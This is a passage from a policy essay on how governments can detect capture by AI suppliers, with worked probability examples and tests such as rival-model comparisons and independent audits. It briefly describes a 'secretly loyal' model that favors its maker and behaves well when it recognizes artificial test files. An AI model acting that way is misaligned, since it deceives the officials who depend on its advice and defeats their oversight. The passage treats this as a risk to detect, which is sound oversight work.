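Suppose that suppliers have captured 10 of a country's 1,000 agencies. Suppose also that one of these signs appears in 80 percent of captured agencies and 20 percent of the others. An investigator would find the sign in 8 captured agencies and 198 others. Only 8 of the 206 agencies with the sign, or about 4 percent, would be captured.

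More signs help if they are independent. With two signs of the same strength, the probability of capture rises to about 14 percent, and with four it reaches 72 percent. But real signs often share a cause. An excellent product could explain the renewed contracts, the loyal users and the friendly politicians, so all three together might be little better evidence than one.

An incriminating email would be strong evidence of capture, but failing to find one would hardly clear an agency. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agencies are captured, and investigators would find such an email in 20 percent of the captured agencies but in only one in 1,000 of the others. They would expect to find about two emails from captured agencies and one misleading email from the rest, so an agency with such an email would have about a two-in-three chance of being captured. They would find no such email in the other eight captured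 agencies.

### Tests for agencies that use AI

Governments can run experiments on the AI systems they buy, which they could never do with a railroad, so they don't have to wait for signs of capture to appear.

An agency could test whether it can manage without its supplier by choosing some offices at random, having them work without the supplier's systems for a month, and comparing their missed deadlines and overtime with those of other offices. Staff can put off a lot of work for a day, but in a month the agency has to pay salaries and benefits at least once. Offices that protect lives should keep the supplier's systems ready as a backup. The agency would also have to check that the replacement didn't run on the same company's model under another name.

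If a government couldn't go a month without its AI supplier, the supplier could make demands, but that wouldn't show that it had made any. Hospitals can't go a month without electricity either, and power companies don't run them. But electric utilities usually have a legal duty to serve their customers, while an AI company may be free to refuse.

**Do rival models give the same advice about the supplier?** Suppose officials prepare 100 case files about whether to investigate the supplier, and a copy of each that names an invented company instead. The supplier's model recommends leniency in 70 of the originals and 50 of the copies. A rival's model recommends it in 52 of the originals and 50 of the copies. The supplier's model seems to favor its maker. If the supplier's reputation justified the extra leniency, the rival's model would probably have shown a similar gap.

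Small slants are harder to find. If the supplier's model recommended leniency in 56 percent of the originals and 50 percent of the copies, officials would need roughly 550 of each to be fairly sure the gap wasn't due to chance. The comparison would also miss a bias that all the models shared, such as one against licensing AI companies. A secretly loyal model might recognize an artificial file and behave well, so officials should include real cases and have some people analyze them without AI.

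**Who may audit the system?** The September 2026 accord apparently lets companies choose their own outside auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. An agency could instead require in its contract that the legislature's own auditors be allowed to inspect the model and its training records. Kwon and colleagues found that auditors who see only a model's outputs can miss a secret loyalty. A supplier might refuse because it fears theft of its technology. The agency could then offer inspections on the supplier's premises. If the supplier still refused, fear of theft would be a less likely explanation.

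**Does the company ever lose on something it cares about?** Anthropic did in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's ban on foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, led the company to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone. According to the senators' letter, the government lifted the last restrictions 18 days later. Such an expensive loss is good evidence that Anthropic didn't control the department's decisions that month, although it doesn't rule out influence by another company.

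Counting the decisions a company loses can mislead, as it would for the Southern Pacific, because a company may fight hard in public over things it doesn't need. Investigators should therefore list a company's most important interests before they know how the decisions turn out, using its lobbying reports, warnings to investors and, if they can get them, internal plans. Otherwise, they could too easily decide afterward that whatever the company lost had mattered to it.
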